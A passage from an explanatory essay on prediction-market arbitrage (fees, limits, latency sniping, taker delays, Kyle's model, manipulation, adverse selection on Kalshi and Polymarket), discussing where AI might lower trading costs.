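Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting. Kalshi pays interest on traders' collateral, and Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar there than on Polymarket, though the exchanges also differ in other ways. Within Polymarket, these contracts trade closer to a dollar in markets where the NegRisk Adapter returns some of the money early. However, the 4% reward could lead traders to want a higher return for holding anything else, because they can earn it without risk about the outcome by holding both YES and NO. Gebele and Matthes do not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

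### Thin order books and half-finished trades

A market that resolves next week ties up money only briefly, but the trader may not be able to buy much. Suppose someone with $10,000 finds a set at 97 cents and hopes to make $309. If the order books hold only 200 sets at that price and another 300 at 99 cents, the trader makes $6 on the first batch and $3 on the second, before fees. A person who needed an evening to compare the resolution rules would sensibly pass up the $9.

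The trader may also complete only half of the trade. Suppose a trader buys YES at 61 cents on one exchange, but somebody has just taken the 36-cent NO on the other. Reselling the YES at a bid of 59 would lose two cents, which is tolerable occasionally. But offers often disappear because traders are reacting to news. If the news is bad for YES, other traders will rush to buy the cheap NO, and the YES may sell for only 50 cents. A trader who gains three cents when both purchases succeed and loses 11 when only one does will lose money overall if more than about 21% of attempts fail, even without fees.

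### Two exchanges, two sets of rules

A trade across two exchanges has all these costs, plus the risk that the two contracts may not pay on the same event. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, the other study by Gebele and Matthes, used language models to match 102,275 events, excluding sport, on ten exchanges up to August 2025. About 6% had a related contract on another exchange. The researchers could compare prices on seven of the ten exchanges, and the prices of matched contracts typically stayed 2% to 4% apart after fees and spreads, even in the busiest markets. Some pairs offered an apparent riskless profit for nearly all the time both contracts were open, while in others fees cancelled out the price difference.

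The study also simulated a trader who always put everything into the pair with the highest annual return and held it until resolution. This trader made 1,219% in 15 trades over 800 days. A real trader doing the same would have taken a large risk, because one falsely matched pair could wipe out the whole sum. The matching procedure had a false-positive rate below 2%, but if 2% of the chosen pairs were false matches, 15 trades would have a 26% chance of including at least one.

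In one such match from the study, Kalshi's contract on the highest temperature in New York used readings from Central Park, while Polymarket's used LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Both the language model and the person checking its work misclassified the two contracts. A trader who bought YES on one and NO on the other could have lost both bets.

Even for the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket and Kalshi defined winning differently. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on news networks calling the race, and Kalshi's depended on the inauguration. If the networks had called the race for Trump but somebody else had taken office, YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would both have paid, and a trader holding NO on Polymarket and YES on Kalshi would have received nothing. As with a misread contract, a 3% risk of receiving nothing is enough to cancel the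 expected profit from a three-cent gap.

Before election night, the two prices differed by an average of about three cents after trading costs, and by as much as seven for sustained periods. Interest lost while waiting for payment doesn't explain the gap, because a three-cent gain on a pair bought the day before the election and paid at the inauguration, 77 days later, would be worth 15.5% a year. The study concludes that American regulation, which kept the two exchanges' customers partly separate, was only part of the explanation.

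An exchange may also fail. In 2012, when Betfair and Intrade prices on Mitt Romney differed by ten cents, Rothschild and Pennock noted in *The Extent of Price Misalignment* that some traders feared one of the two exchanges would close and they would lose their money. Intrade had closed by 2016. Rothschild and Pennock also pointed out that the exchanges used different currencies, so a change in the exchange rate could erase the profit.

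### PredictIt

PredictIt shows how an exchange's own rules can keep price gaps open. Victoria University of Wellington opened the US political prediction market in 2014 as a research project, under conditions set by the US regulator. During the 2016 and 2020 elections, a trader could hold at most $850 in any one contract, and each contract could have only 5,000 traders. PredictIt also charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, according to the industry guide Prediction Markets World. Zitzewitz's *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2026) uses PredictIt as its case study.

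After Joe Biden won in 2020, PredictIt's prices still seemed to give Trump about a 10% chance of overturning the result. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* rejects the explanation that traders were sensibly allowing for Trump's lawsuits, citing prices in other PredictIt markets, such as the one on the Electoral College margin.

Suppose that after the presidential election had taken place, a trader was certain Biden had won and could buy contracts on him at 90 cents. PredictIt's $850 limit allows 944 contracts, which pay $944. PredictIt takes $9.44 of the profit and another $46.73 when the trader withdraws the money, leaving a gain of $38. *Limits of Current US Prediction Markets (PredictIt Case Study)*, a blog post by someone who works in finance, discusses the common argument that anybody who really knows better than the market should be rich. On PredictIt, the limit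 and fees keep the gain small even for a trader who is certain of the outcome.

PredictIt's fee on profits also affected some gaps much more than others, because it applied to the profit on the winning contract without deducting the trader's loss on the other. Suppose only two candidates can win, and NO costs 46 cents on each. A trader buys both for 92 cents and collects a dollar. The winning NO makes 54 cents, so PredictIt takes 10% of that, or 5.4 cents, and the trader keeps 2.6 cents of the eight-cent gap.

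Now suppose NO costs two cents on the favorite and 90 on the outsider, again 92 in total. If the favorite wins, the fee is one cent and the trader keeps seven. If the outsider wins, the two-cent NO makes a profit of 98 cents and the fee is 9.8 cents. The trader then loses 1.8 cents, so the eight-cent gap that was riskless arbitrage in the earlier market is a bet in this one.

*Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets* (Sethi, 2016) describes a case on PredictIt in which the prices for which party would win the presidency added up to 108%. Buying NO on all three listed outcomes cost $1.96 and guaranteed a $2.00 payout. PredictIt asked traders to put up only the most they could lose on linked contracts like these, so without fees the trade would have required no money, and traders would have lost nothing by waiting for the payout.

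Because of the profit fee, nobody could buy all three NO contracts without risking a loss. The contracts cost an average of 65 cents, so at least one cost that much or more. If that one lost, the other two would have made a combined profit of at least 69 cents. The fee on that profit would have been about seven cents, more than the four-cent gain on the whole set.

Some fees don't push the price away from the true probability. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts with a model in which the two are equal, and then adds fees. A fee on winnings generally makes them differ, but a trading fee that is the same on both sides of a contract keeps them equal. Kalshi's fee is of the second kind, since its formula charges the same for YES at 61 cents as for NO at 39 cents.

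In *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, Stershic and Gujral (2020) found that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced compared with those on the University of Iowa's market, which charged no trading fees. PredictIt's theoretical arbitrage profits were large in 2016 and smaller in the markets for 2020. They blame PredictIt's profit fee and position limits. Iowa limited positions too, so the fee may have mattered more, but the comparison can't settle this because PredictIt's markets usually ran longer.

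A market can pick most winners even when its prices add up to well over 100%. PredictIt had contradictory prices of this kind, yet a study of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, quoted in Good Authority's *The Perils of Election Prediction Markets*, found that 93% of its markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. These figures are not a fair ranking because the exchanges did not all offer the same questions.

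### Which of these costs AI can lower

AI can greatly reduce the work of finding a gap and checking the rules. Matching the 102,275 events took about 200 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or around 2,000 per event, which is roughly three pages of text. A person who spent ten minutes on each event would need more than eight years of full-time work. A model can also monitor disputes and rule changes after the trade.

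AI might even help with the problem that Shleifer and Vishny described, in which clients withdraw their money because they can't tell a good trade that has temporarily lost value from a bad one. A client could use a capable model to check that a pair of contracts is bound to pay a dollar, if the fund was willing to disclose the trade.

Other obstacles remain however intelligent the trader is. PredictIt's 5% withdrawal fee would have applied to a superhuman forecaster too. If an order book has 500 sets for sale, traders can buy no more than 500 in total, however many programs are trading. Careful reading lowers the risk that two contracts will pay differently, but part of that risk comes from decisions not yet made, such as how an exchange will rule on an event its rules don't cover.

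The Fed example combines several of these costs. A trader buys YES for 61 cents on Kalshi and NO for 36 cents on an exchange that charges no fee. The figures are in cents per pair.

| | Paid in one week | Paid in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Kalshi's fee | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| Interest forgone at 4% a year | −0.07 | −1.95 |
| 1% risk that neither contract pays | −1.00 | −1.00 |
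| Expected profit | 0.26 | −1.62 |

The table leaves out the cost of the search. If a person spends $20 worth of time finding and checking the pair, and only 200 pairs are for sale, the search costs ten cents per pair and neither trade is worth making. If an AI did the same work for a few cents, the one-week trade would be slightly profitable, but the six-month trade would still lose money. Better AI should shrink gaps until they are about as large as the remaining costs, which are smallest for contracts that are about to resolve.

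Traders can close gaps without AI, or even computers, when the other costs are low. Rhode and Strumpf found that arbitrage was rare and short-lived in New York's election betting between 1884 and 1928, according to Stershic and Gujral's survey of earlier research.

### When a lasting gap counts against efficiency

A market can be efficient and still have price gaps that aren't worth trading after costs. A set that costs 97 cents and pays $1 in two years is consistent with efficiency, because the buyer could earn more at 4% interest. Sethi's $1.96 set is also consistent with it, because no one could buy that set without risk. These gaps reflect interest rates and the exchange's rules, and they would stay open even if every trader noticed them.

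The differences between exchanges are stronger evidence of inefficiency. The 2% to 4% is net of fees and spreads, and related contracts were typically open for several weeks. Six weeks of interest at 4% a year is less than half a cent on the dollar. The study that Good Authority quotes also found that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks before the 2024 election, when many contracts were close to paying out and waiting should have cost least.

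Several explanations remain. Traders may have worried that the contracts would pay differently or that an exchange would fail, and some could not legally use both exchanges. Those are real risks and barriers, but it may also be that too few people had found the matching contracts, which would mean that prices did not reflect public information. The price records can't separate these explanations, but changes in the gaps as AI gets cheaper may. If the gaps close once AI makes it almost free to find matching contracts, finding them was probably the main obstacle; otherwise, it was probably something else.

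A gap that nobody can profit from still matters to people who read prices as probabilities. If a contract on the same event costs 61 cents on one exchange and 64 cents on another, at least one price is wrong as a probability. The costs of arbitrage explain why traders leave the gap open, but they don't show which price is more accurate.

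## The race to trade on news first

Latency arbitrage avoids most of the obstacles that keep other price gaps open. The trader buys a single contract and can resell it within seconds, so the trade ties up little money and doesn't depend on a second purchase. It is difficult because many other traders want to make the same trade.

Suppose the home team in a football match has a 60% chance of winning, and a maker is offering 500 YES contracts at 61 cents. The home team scores, raising its chance to 80%. A trader who pays for a fast data feed from the stadium learns of the goal several seconds before television viewers, and the trader's program immediately sends an order to buy. The maker's program receives the news a moment later and sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so it sells all 500 contracts to the trader before it reaches the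 cancellation, which it rejects.

Traders call this sniping. The sniper has paid $305 for contracts now worth about $400. At Polymarket's rate for sport, the fee would be $5.95, leaving a profit of $89. The maker has lost $95. The referee may still disallow the goal, but the sniper can avoid that risk by paying another fee to resell quickly at close to 80 cents.

The same thing happens with Polymarket's contracts on whether Bitcoin will rise over the next five or 15 minutes. Here the news is Bitcoin's price on Binance, a large crypto exchange. *OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) recorded both exchanges on 54 days between February and May 2026 and found 15,148 occasions when Bitcoin moved by at least 0.05% within a second. In 4,272 of them, the best bid on Polymarket moved the same way within two seconds, after a median of 347 milliseconds. A program can easily trade in that time, but a person can't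 notice the move and click that quickly.

Young had built the recorder to trade on this lag, but failed. A statistical model that used 43 measurements of the two markets predicted the outcomes slightly less accurately than Polymarket's prices did. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, was 0.165, compared with 0.163 for the prices (lower is better). Simulated trades lost money after fees. A newcomer therefore can't necessarily profit from a lag, even one that anyone can measure.

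### Who pays for the snipers' profits

Makers have to recover their losses from somebody. Suppose 100 traders each take one contract from a maker who bids 59 cents and asks 61. The maker earns one cent from each of 95 ordinary traders, because both prices are a cent away from the fair price of 60. The other five are snipers who pay 61 cents for a contract that is now worth 80. The maker gains 95 cents from the ordinary traders and loses 95 cents to the snipers. In general, the maker breaks even when

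half the spread = share of trades that are snipes × jump in the contract's value.

If snipers make up 10% of trades instead of 5%, the maker has to widen the spread from two cents to four, and ordinary traders pay for it.

A maker who updates prices slowly needs a wider spread too. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models this in terms of how far the true price can move before the maker's next update. If the price moves at random, the typical move grows with the square root of the time between updates, so a maker who takes four times as long to update faces moves about twice as large.

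Makers can also offer fewer contracts. With 50 contracts on sale instead of 500, the goal would have cost the maker $9.50. But ordinary traders with larger orders would then pay more.

Spreads in basketball markets fit this account. Cheng and colleagues measured a median spread of 3.9% before games and 10.3% during play, when any basket can make an offer stale. Some of the increase may come from the fall in the losing team's price as the game goes on, since a one-cent spread is a larger percentage of a lower price.

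### What faster trading did to stock markets

The race is older in stock markets, where researchers have measured it better. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) compared the prices of a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 index of American shares. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute but were almost unrelated over a millisecond. A jump in one price therefore gave fast traders a brief chance to trade the other at its old price.

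The median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities mostly rose and fell with the market's volatility, and competition did not reduce it. The three economists estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

Competition shortened the opportunities without making them less profitable because a sniper's profit depends on how far the news moves the price and how many contracts are on offer. In the football example, the sniper makes $89 whether the maker is one second late or one millisecond late. Faster competition changes who gets the $89 and how much they have to spend on equipment to get it.

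Profits do not always hold up this well. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied traders on Binance who exchange one currency for another through a third because the indirect route is cheaper. The usual time between their two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, and the price advantage of the indirect route also shrank.

The whole race is hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the losers, whose orders arrive too late to change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by obtaining the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

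The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a rival's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money. Across all 100 shares, though, that adds up to about £27 million a year. Races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races.

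Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Both estimates are extrapolations from nine weeks of data from one exchange. The evidence on the London races is stronger because the researchers could see both winners and losers.

Identical AI traders would still leave arbitrage profits to be made on a continuous exchange. Even if every firm had the same software, the same computers and the news at exactly the same moment, the exchange would process one firm's message before the others, and that firm would make the profit, though luck would decide which firm it was.

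### Bots on Polymarket and Kalshi

Bots were already making much of the money on Polymarket by early 2026. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, judged from the public leaderboard that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts were bots. One account reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 in a month by trading short-term crypto contracts whose prices lagged behind price moves on Binance and other exchanges.

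A leaderboard lists only winners, so it doesn't show how many bots lost money. The $300 account became well known because it did so well, while Young's failure is public only because Young chose to publish it. A bot's profit also doesn't have to come from sniping, since makers use bots too.

In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, Armani (2026) looked at takers in Polymarket's "up or down" crypto markets between February 15 and March 15, 2026. Bots accounted for 55% of volume in five-minute markets, 62% in 15-minute markets, 45% in hourly markets and 31% in longer ones. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, while 43,898 casual accounts made 166,000.

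Armani counted an account as a bot if it made at least 1,000 trades over ten or more days, and as a "heavy" bot if it made 10,000 and was active at nearly all hours of the day. This test could miss bots that trade rarely and include people who tap a button in an automated app. But the pattern makes sense, because a 100-millisecond advantage is worth more when a contract lasts five minutes than when it lasts a week.

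Kalshi's trades do not appear on a public blockchain, so outsiders can't classify its accounts in the same way. The closest evidence comes from its election markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of volume. They were the only group to make money, earning 1.5% after fees on the amount they traded. People who traded once lost 55.9%. Anyone who makes 5,000 trades is probably using a program or watching the market all day. But election news usually arrives more slowly than goals do, so good judgment may explain more of their profit than speed does.

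### Delays, fees and average prices

The most direct way for an exchange to protect makers is to hold a taker's order for a moment before matching it. If the exchange in the football example did this for one second, the maker's cancellation could arrive in time and the sniper would get nothing. Kraken's *Maker Protection*, a guide to a similar rule on a crypto exchange, says the rule is meant to give makers time to react to new information.

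Polymarket has used a one-second delay in sports markets, and its current rules let the length of the delay vary by market. Its change log and fee schedules show that it has changed the delay, the fees and how it decides outcomes on short crypto contracts.

| Date in 2026 | Rule for short crypto contracts |
|---|---|
| January 7 | First taker fee, on 15-minute contracts, with a peak of 1.56% |
| August 7 | Average prices instead of a single price to decide the outcome |
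| August 17 | Taker delay of 50 milliseconds instead of 250 |
| September 4 | Taker delay of 150 milliseconds |
| November 20 | Fee at a price of 50 cents falls from 1.75 cents to 1.25 on five- and 15-minute Bitcoin contracts, and to 0.25 on other crypto contracts |

Polymarket gives no reason for shortening the delay and then tripling it 18 days later. It may have found that 50 milliseconds left makers too exposed.

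Polymarket's 150-millisecond delay puts takers at a disadvantage because they can't cancel an order while Polymarket is holding it. Makers can withdraw their offers if the price moves in the taker's favor during the delay, but the order goes through if the price moves against the taker. This affects ordinary traders as well as snipers.

Crypto.com makes customers wait three seconds when they bet on a game but exempts market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). The exemption lets market makers update their offers while customers wait. Kalshi has also filed with its regulator to delay certain orders, according to the crypto exchange MEXC's news pages, but the filing did not specify whose.

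The British betting exchange Betfair suspends trading after a goal. In 100 matches from the 2024/25 season, its prices had reacted to 97% of goals by the next minute and 99% by the minute after that, according to *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026). The data is recorded in whole minutes, so it can't show who traded in the seconds before the suspension.

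Fees instead make small snipes unprofitable. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes the January fee as a response to traders who had exploited the absence of fees. Under the schedule that applied until November 20, a taker at 50 cents could profit only if the offer was wrong by more than 1.75 cents. On an Ethereum contract, the threshold is now 0.25 cents. Polymarket also returns up to 60% of the fee to its most active takers, who are probably often bots, so the fee discourages them less than it does others.

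Trading on large jumps remains profitable despite the fee, which took only $5.95 of the $95 in the football example. Polymarket passes up to 15% of its fees on to makers. A top-tier maker who lost $95 on that trade would get 89 cents back, though it would also earn rebates on ordinary trades.

Settling a contract on an average price reduces the value of late news. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract used to depend on a single price at the end, so a jump in the last second could decide the outcome. It now depends on a 60-second average. A jump in the last second affects only about a sixtieth of that average, so traders gain less from seeing it first.

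### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, the frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Polymarket US, the company's American exchange, uses the usual continuous design, which processes orders one at a time. The best price has priority, and among offers at the same price, the oldest does.

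In the football example, the maker would usually have time to cancel before the batch closed. If the maker didn't cancel and five fast traders all tried to buy the 500 contracts, it would not matter whose order arrived first. Each could get the contracts only by outbidding the others, so they would push the price up towards 80 cents, and most of the gain would go to the maker.

Speed would still matter if the news arrived just before a batch closed. A sniper who is one millisecond faster than the maker can use that lead every time on a continuous exchange. If each batch lasts 100 milliseconds, the sniper can use it only when the news arrives within a particular one-millisecond window, which happens about 1% of the time.

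Batching orders also treats makers and takers alike, while a taker delay favors makers on every trade. Waiting a tenth of a second would make little difference to someone betting on an election.

The proposal fits Bitcoin contracts better than live sport. It assumes that many traders get the news at almost the same time, as they do when they all watch Binance. A person in the stadium may know about a goal several seconds, or dozens of batches, before other traders. If that person is the only buyer who knows, nobody else will bid the price up. To protect makers, the batches would have to last longer than that head start, and everyone else would have to wait that long to trade during a game.

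### Where language models can compete

A large language model reads a text and then produces its answer one token at a time, which commonly takes between a few tenths of a second and several seconds. AI superforecasters take much longer because they research each question. A program that only compares Bitcoin's price on two exchanges can trade before a large model has finished its first sentence. Smaller models can classify a headline in milliseconds, but they are less reliable when the wording is subtle.

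However, better models can still improve the fast programs by working before the news arrives. A large model could calculate in advance what a contract should cost after a goal by either team in any minute of the match, and a simple program could then look up the answer. The model could also write that program, or warn a market maker to withdraw offers before a scheduled announcement.

Models have more time to trade on news when traders need to work out what it means. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) examined Kalshi's minute-by-minute prices in 1,438 NBA games. They estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price and the state of play, and compared changes in that estimate with changes in the market price. When the estimate rose by ten percentage points within a minute, the price typically rose by only 6.4 points, then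 kept drifting upward for several minutes.

Errors in the estimated probabilities, or small differences between the game's clock and the market's, could explain part of the shortfall, but would not easily explain a drift that lasts several minutes. When trading was busy, prices responded quickly to conspicuous events such as three-point shots, but they responded much less completely when trading was thin. Angelini and De Angelis found no simple way to profit after paying the spread, so even a model that calculated the right price at once might have gained nothing by accepting posted prices.

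Earlier football research cited by Angelini and De Angelis found that prices adjusted quickly and fully to goals scored just before half-time. Such a goal is easy to interpret, and little else happens for the next 15 minutes. Basketball traders face a new score, foul or turnover every few seconds.

A language model has its best chance of winning this race when the news is ambiguous. Suppose the Fed leaves interest rates unchanged but rewrites two sentences of its statement. A simple program can detect that there was no cut today, but it can't interpret what the new wording implies about a cut before the end of the year. A model that reads the statement and compares it with previous ones in ten seconds could trade well before a person who needs two minutes. But traders can disagree about what the new wording means for the contract's value in a way they wouldn't about a goal, so trading early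 is profitable only if the model has read the statement correctly.

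## How informed traders change prices

A model that correctly interprets the Fed's new wording gives its owner information that the price does not yet reflect. Economists call someone who trades on such information an informed trader. Other people can see the orders and may guess that somebody knows something. They can't be sure, because orders also come from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about the outcome. For example, a noise trader might buy YES out of loyalty to a candidate or for fun.

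### One informed trader in a noisy market

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how far the price should move in this situation. The model has one informed trader, a group of noise traders, and market makers who compete with each other. In its simplest version, there is a single round of trading:

1. Everybody starts with the same estimate of the contract's value, *p*₀. The true value *v* differs from it by a random amount that follows a bell curve with variance Σ₀.
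2. The informed trader learns *v* and orders *x* contracts. A negative number means selling.
3. The noise traders together order *u* contracts. This number is random, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ.
4. The market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and fills it at a price equal to the best estimate of *v* given that total.

A large total could mean good news or just a lot of noise, so the market maker raises the price by a fixed amount λ for each contract in the total:

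price = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*).

The informed trader expects the noise to average zero, so they expect a profit of *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*). Buying one more contract raises the price of all the others. The profit is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ), an order that on average moves the price halfway to *v*.

The market maker chooses λ knowing that the informed trader will behave this way. Write β for 1/(2λ), the size of the informed order for each cent of mispricing. The best estimate of *v* then requires

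λ = βΣ₀ / (β²Σ₀ + σ²),

which is the covariance between the value and the total order, divided by the variance of the total order. Putting 1/(2λ) in place of β gives

λ = √Σ₀ / (2σ).

Price impact therefore equals the square root of the initial variance, divided by twice the standard deviation of noise trading. Orders move the price a lot when the value is very uncertain and there is little noise trading.

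Suppose the market's estimate for the Fed contract is 60 cents and the informed trader's better estimate is 70. The better estimate stands in for *v*, although the contract will eventually pay a dollar or nothing. If √Σ₀ is 10 cents and σ is 1,000 contracts, λ is 0.005 cents per contract, so an order for 100 contracts moves the price by half a cent. The informed trader orders 1,000. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price rises to 65 cents and the informed trader makes five cents on each contract, or $50. If the noise traders sell 1,000, the orders sum to zero, so the price stays at 60 cents and the informed trader makes $100. If they buy 1,000, the price rises to 70 cents and the informed trader makes nothing.

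The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* show that the round of trading removes exactly half of the initial variance. In the example, the variance falls from 100 to 50, and the typical error falls from 10 cents to about seven.

More noise does not change that result. If σ doubles to 2,000, λ halves and the informed trader orders 2,000 contracts. The price still rises to 65 cents on average, but the trader makes $100 instead of $50. In general, the informed trader's expected profit is σ√Σ₀/2. The noise traders lose that amount, and the market maker breaks even.

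Noise trading therefore pays for research. According to *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, noise traders can push prices away from the truth, but without them informed trading is less profitable, so people collect less information.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that a superhuman forecaster would correct a price at once. A lone forecaster could push the Fed contract to 70 cents by ordering 2,000 contracts, but would pay 70 cents for contracts worth 70 cents. Buying fewer is more profitable. In Kyle's version with many rounds of trading, the trader buys a little at a time, and the price doesn't reflect all of the trader's information until the end. Rivals with the same information would make waiting riskier.

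Real exchanges differ from the model in that makers post their offers before they see the orders. Still, *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) tested the model on trading records from several prediction markets and found strong evidence for it.

### Can a few good traders make a price accurate?

The idea that a few good traders are enough to make prices accurate comes from the University of Iowa's first market, on the 1988 presidential election. Only members of the university could trade, and each could invest at most $500. The market still predicted the candidates' shares of the vote better than opinion polls did. Robert Forsythe and colleagues argued in 1992 that the average participant had the usual biases, such as overrating the candidate they preferred, but that a small group of active, unbiased traders set the price. Economists call this the marginal-trader hypothesis.

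Suppose a candidate's supporters push the price of a contract from 60 cents to 70. An unbiased trader who believes the candidate has a 60% chance of winning will sell to them until they stop buying or the price comes back down. The price can still be right when most traders are wrong, provided the unbiased trader has enough money to keep selling.

Manski objected that a price need not equal the average belief, and his objection applies in full to a market like this. In general, a price *p* is consistent with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that cautious traders bring the price to the average belief weighted by wealth, but this depends on the kind of caution. The result is exact for logarithmic utility, but *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that He and Treich later found it is not exact for the other members of a standard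 family of utility functions.

The marginal-trader hypothesis doesn't depend on the price being an average, so Manski's objection does little to weaken it. The reply to Manski is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because in that reply the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose an informed trader has 1% of the money in the market and puts the chance at 90%, while everyone else puts it at 60%. The weighted average is 60.3%, so the informed trader has barely moved the price. In Kyle's model, a trader with the same information would on average move the price halfway to 90%.

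Kyle's market maker treats every order as evidence, while the traders in the other model stick to their own estimates. A few good traders can therefore make a price accurate if they have a large share of the money or if others learn from their orders.

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf tested the hypothesis on Kalshi's 2024 election markets. The traders' politics didn't explain the prices, although 86% of the traders were men and critics had argued that they were too unrepresentative to forecast an election. The money came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet Kalshi's price favored Donald Trump. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their home area voted.

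Kalshi's prices also scored better than the main poll-based forecasts. In the national race, the four markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This is limited evidence because it depends on a single result. A forecaster who gave Trump 58% every day would score 0.176, and one who gave him 50% would score 0.25. Had Harris won, the first forecaster would have scored 0.336, much worse than the second's 0.25. The state races add less evidence than their number suggests, because battleground states tend to swing together.

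The trading records are better evidence for the hypothesis, and the exceptions fit it too. In 2016, PredictIt had an $850 limit, so unbiased traders couldn't invest enough to outweigh everyone else. Registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, while registered Republicans placed 58%. In 24 House races in 2024 that drew less than $250,000 in total on Kalshi, FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model beat Kalshi's prices, 0.192 to 0.241.

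### Traders who want the price to be wrong

A manipulator trades to move the price, for instance to make a candidate look like the likely winner. In Kyle's model, the manipulator is another noise trader, whose orders contain no information about the outcome and increase the profit that informed traders can make.

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested the effect of manipulators on prices in a laboratory market in 2006. Participants received partial clues about an asset's value and then traded it. In some sessions, the experimenters gave part of the group an extra reward for a higher price. These manipulators bid more, but the other traders knew that some participants wanted a high price and adjusted the prices at which they would trade to compensate. Final prices were about as accurate as in sessions without manipulators. Macey and Enriques (2026) report in *Different Markets, Different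 Regulatory Priorities* that informed traders often earn more in such experiments when a manipulator joins, and that attempts to manipulate real political betting markets have usually moved prices only briefly.

The laboratory traders knew that manipulators were present, and all of them were paying attention. Real traders may lack both advantages. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) simulates how 11 traders with fixed beliefs and limited money respond after an outsider pushes up the price by buying YES shares. They sell YES or buy NO, but this reverses only about 40% of the rise, because by then they have bet as much as they want to, given the risk. Trades can have lasting effects outside simulations too. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) recounts that random trades on Manifold, a play-money exchange, moved prices for weeks, especially in thin markets.

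*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a rich, biased trader in a market where other traders partly follow the price. In the simulation, the biased trader can keep the price inaccurate for a while. According to the paper, much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from exchanges with strict betting limits, where no single person could have spent enough to test whether they could distort the price.

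In Kyle's model, one informed trader can correct a price because other people learn from the trader's orders. The same learning also helps a manipulator, and informed trading and manipulation can look the same to outsiders. During the 2024 campaign, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation was the likely reason for Polymarket's high price on Trump. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the identity and motive of the trader behind the high price became known.

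### Why Kalshi's makers survive informed traders

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) measured Kyle's λ using 41.6 million trades in 478,167 Kalshi markets between July 2021 and March 2026. For each market, they calculated how far the price moved in five minutes for a given surplus of buying over selling. They compared contracts about a single person or company, where a few people may already know the answer, with broad contracts on matters such as inflation or the S&P 500.

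Orders moved prices more in the single-name markets, even after allowing for trading volume. Almost all of the movement was permanent, as expected if the orders carried information. Orders that only strained the market makers' capacity would have moved prices temporarily.

Makers ought to suffer in such markets. The break-even rule for snipes applies to informed buyers too: if 20% of the people buying YES at 50 cents already know that it will pay, a maker who holds the position needs half the spread to be ten cents. The actual figure on Kalshi was about three cents. Yet makers earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract in the single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in the broad ones. (These figures leave out fees and assume that makers hold every position until resolution. Polymarket's records suggest that most makers do.)

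The money came from other takers, who paid too much for YES. Single-name contracts priced between 40 and 49 cents paid out only 37% of the time. On average, the price of YES exceeded its chance of paying out by 4.5 percentage points in these markets and by 0.2 points in the broad markets.

One contract was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and members of the fraternity bought NO. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos didn't attend, and makers lost money to these traders, but so many other people kept buying YES that the makers still ended $29,274 ahead. On a similar contract about the actor Mark Wahlberg, who didn't attend either, they made $1.18 million.

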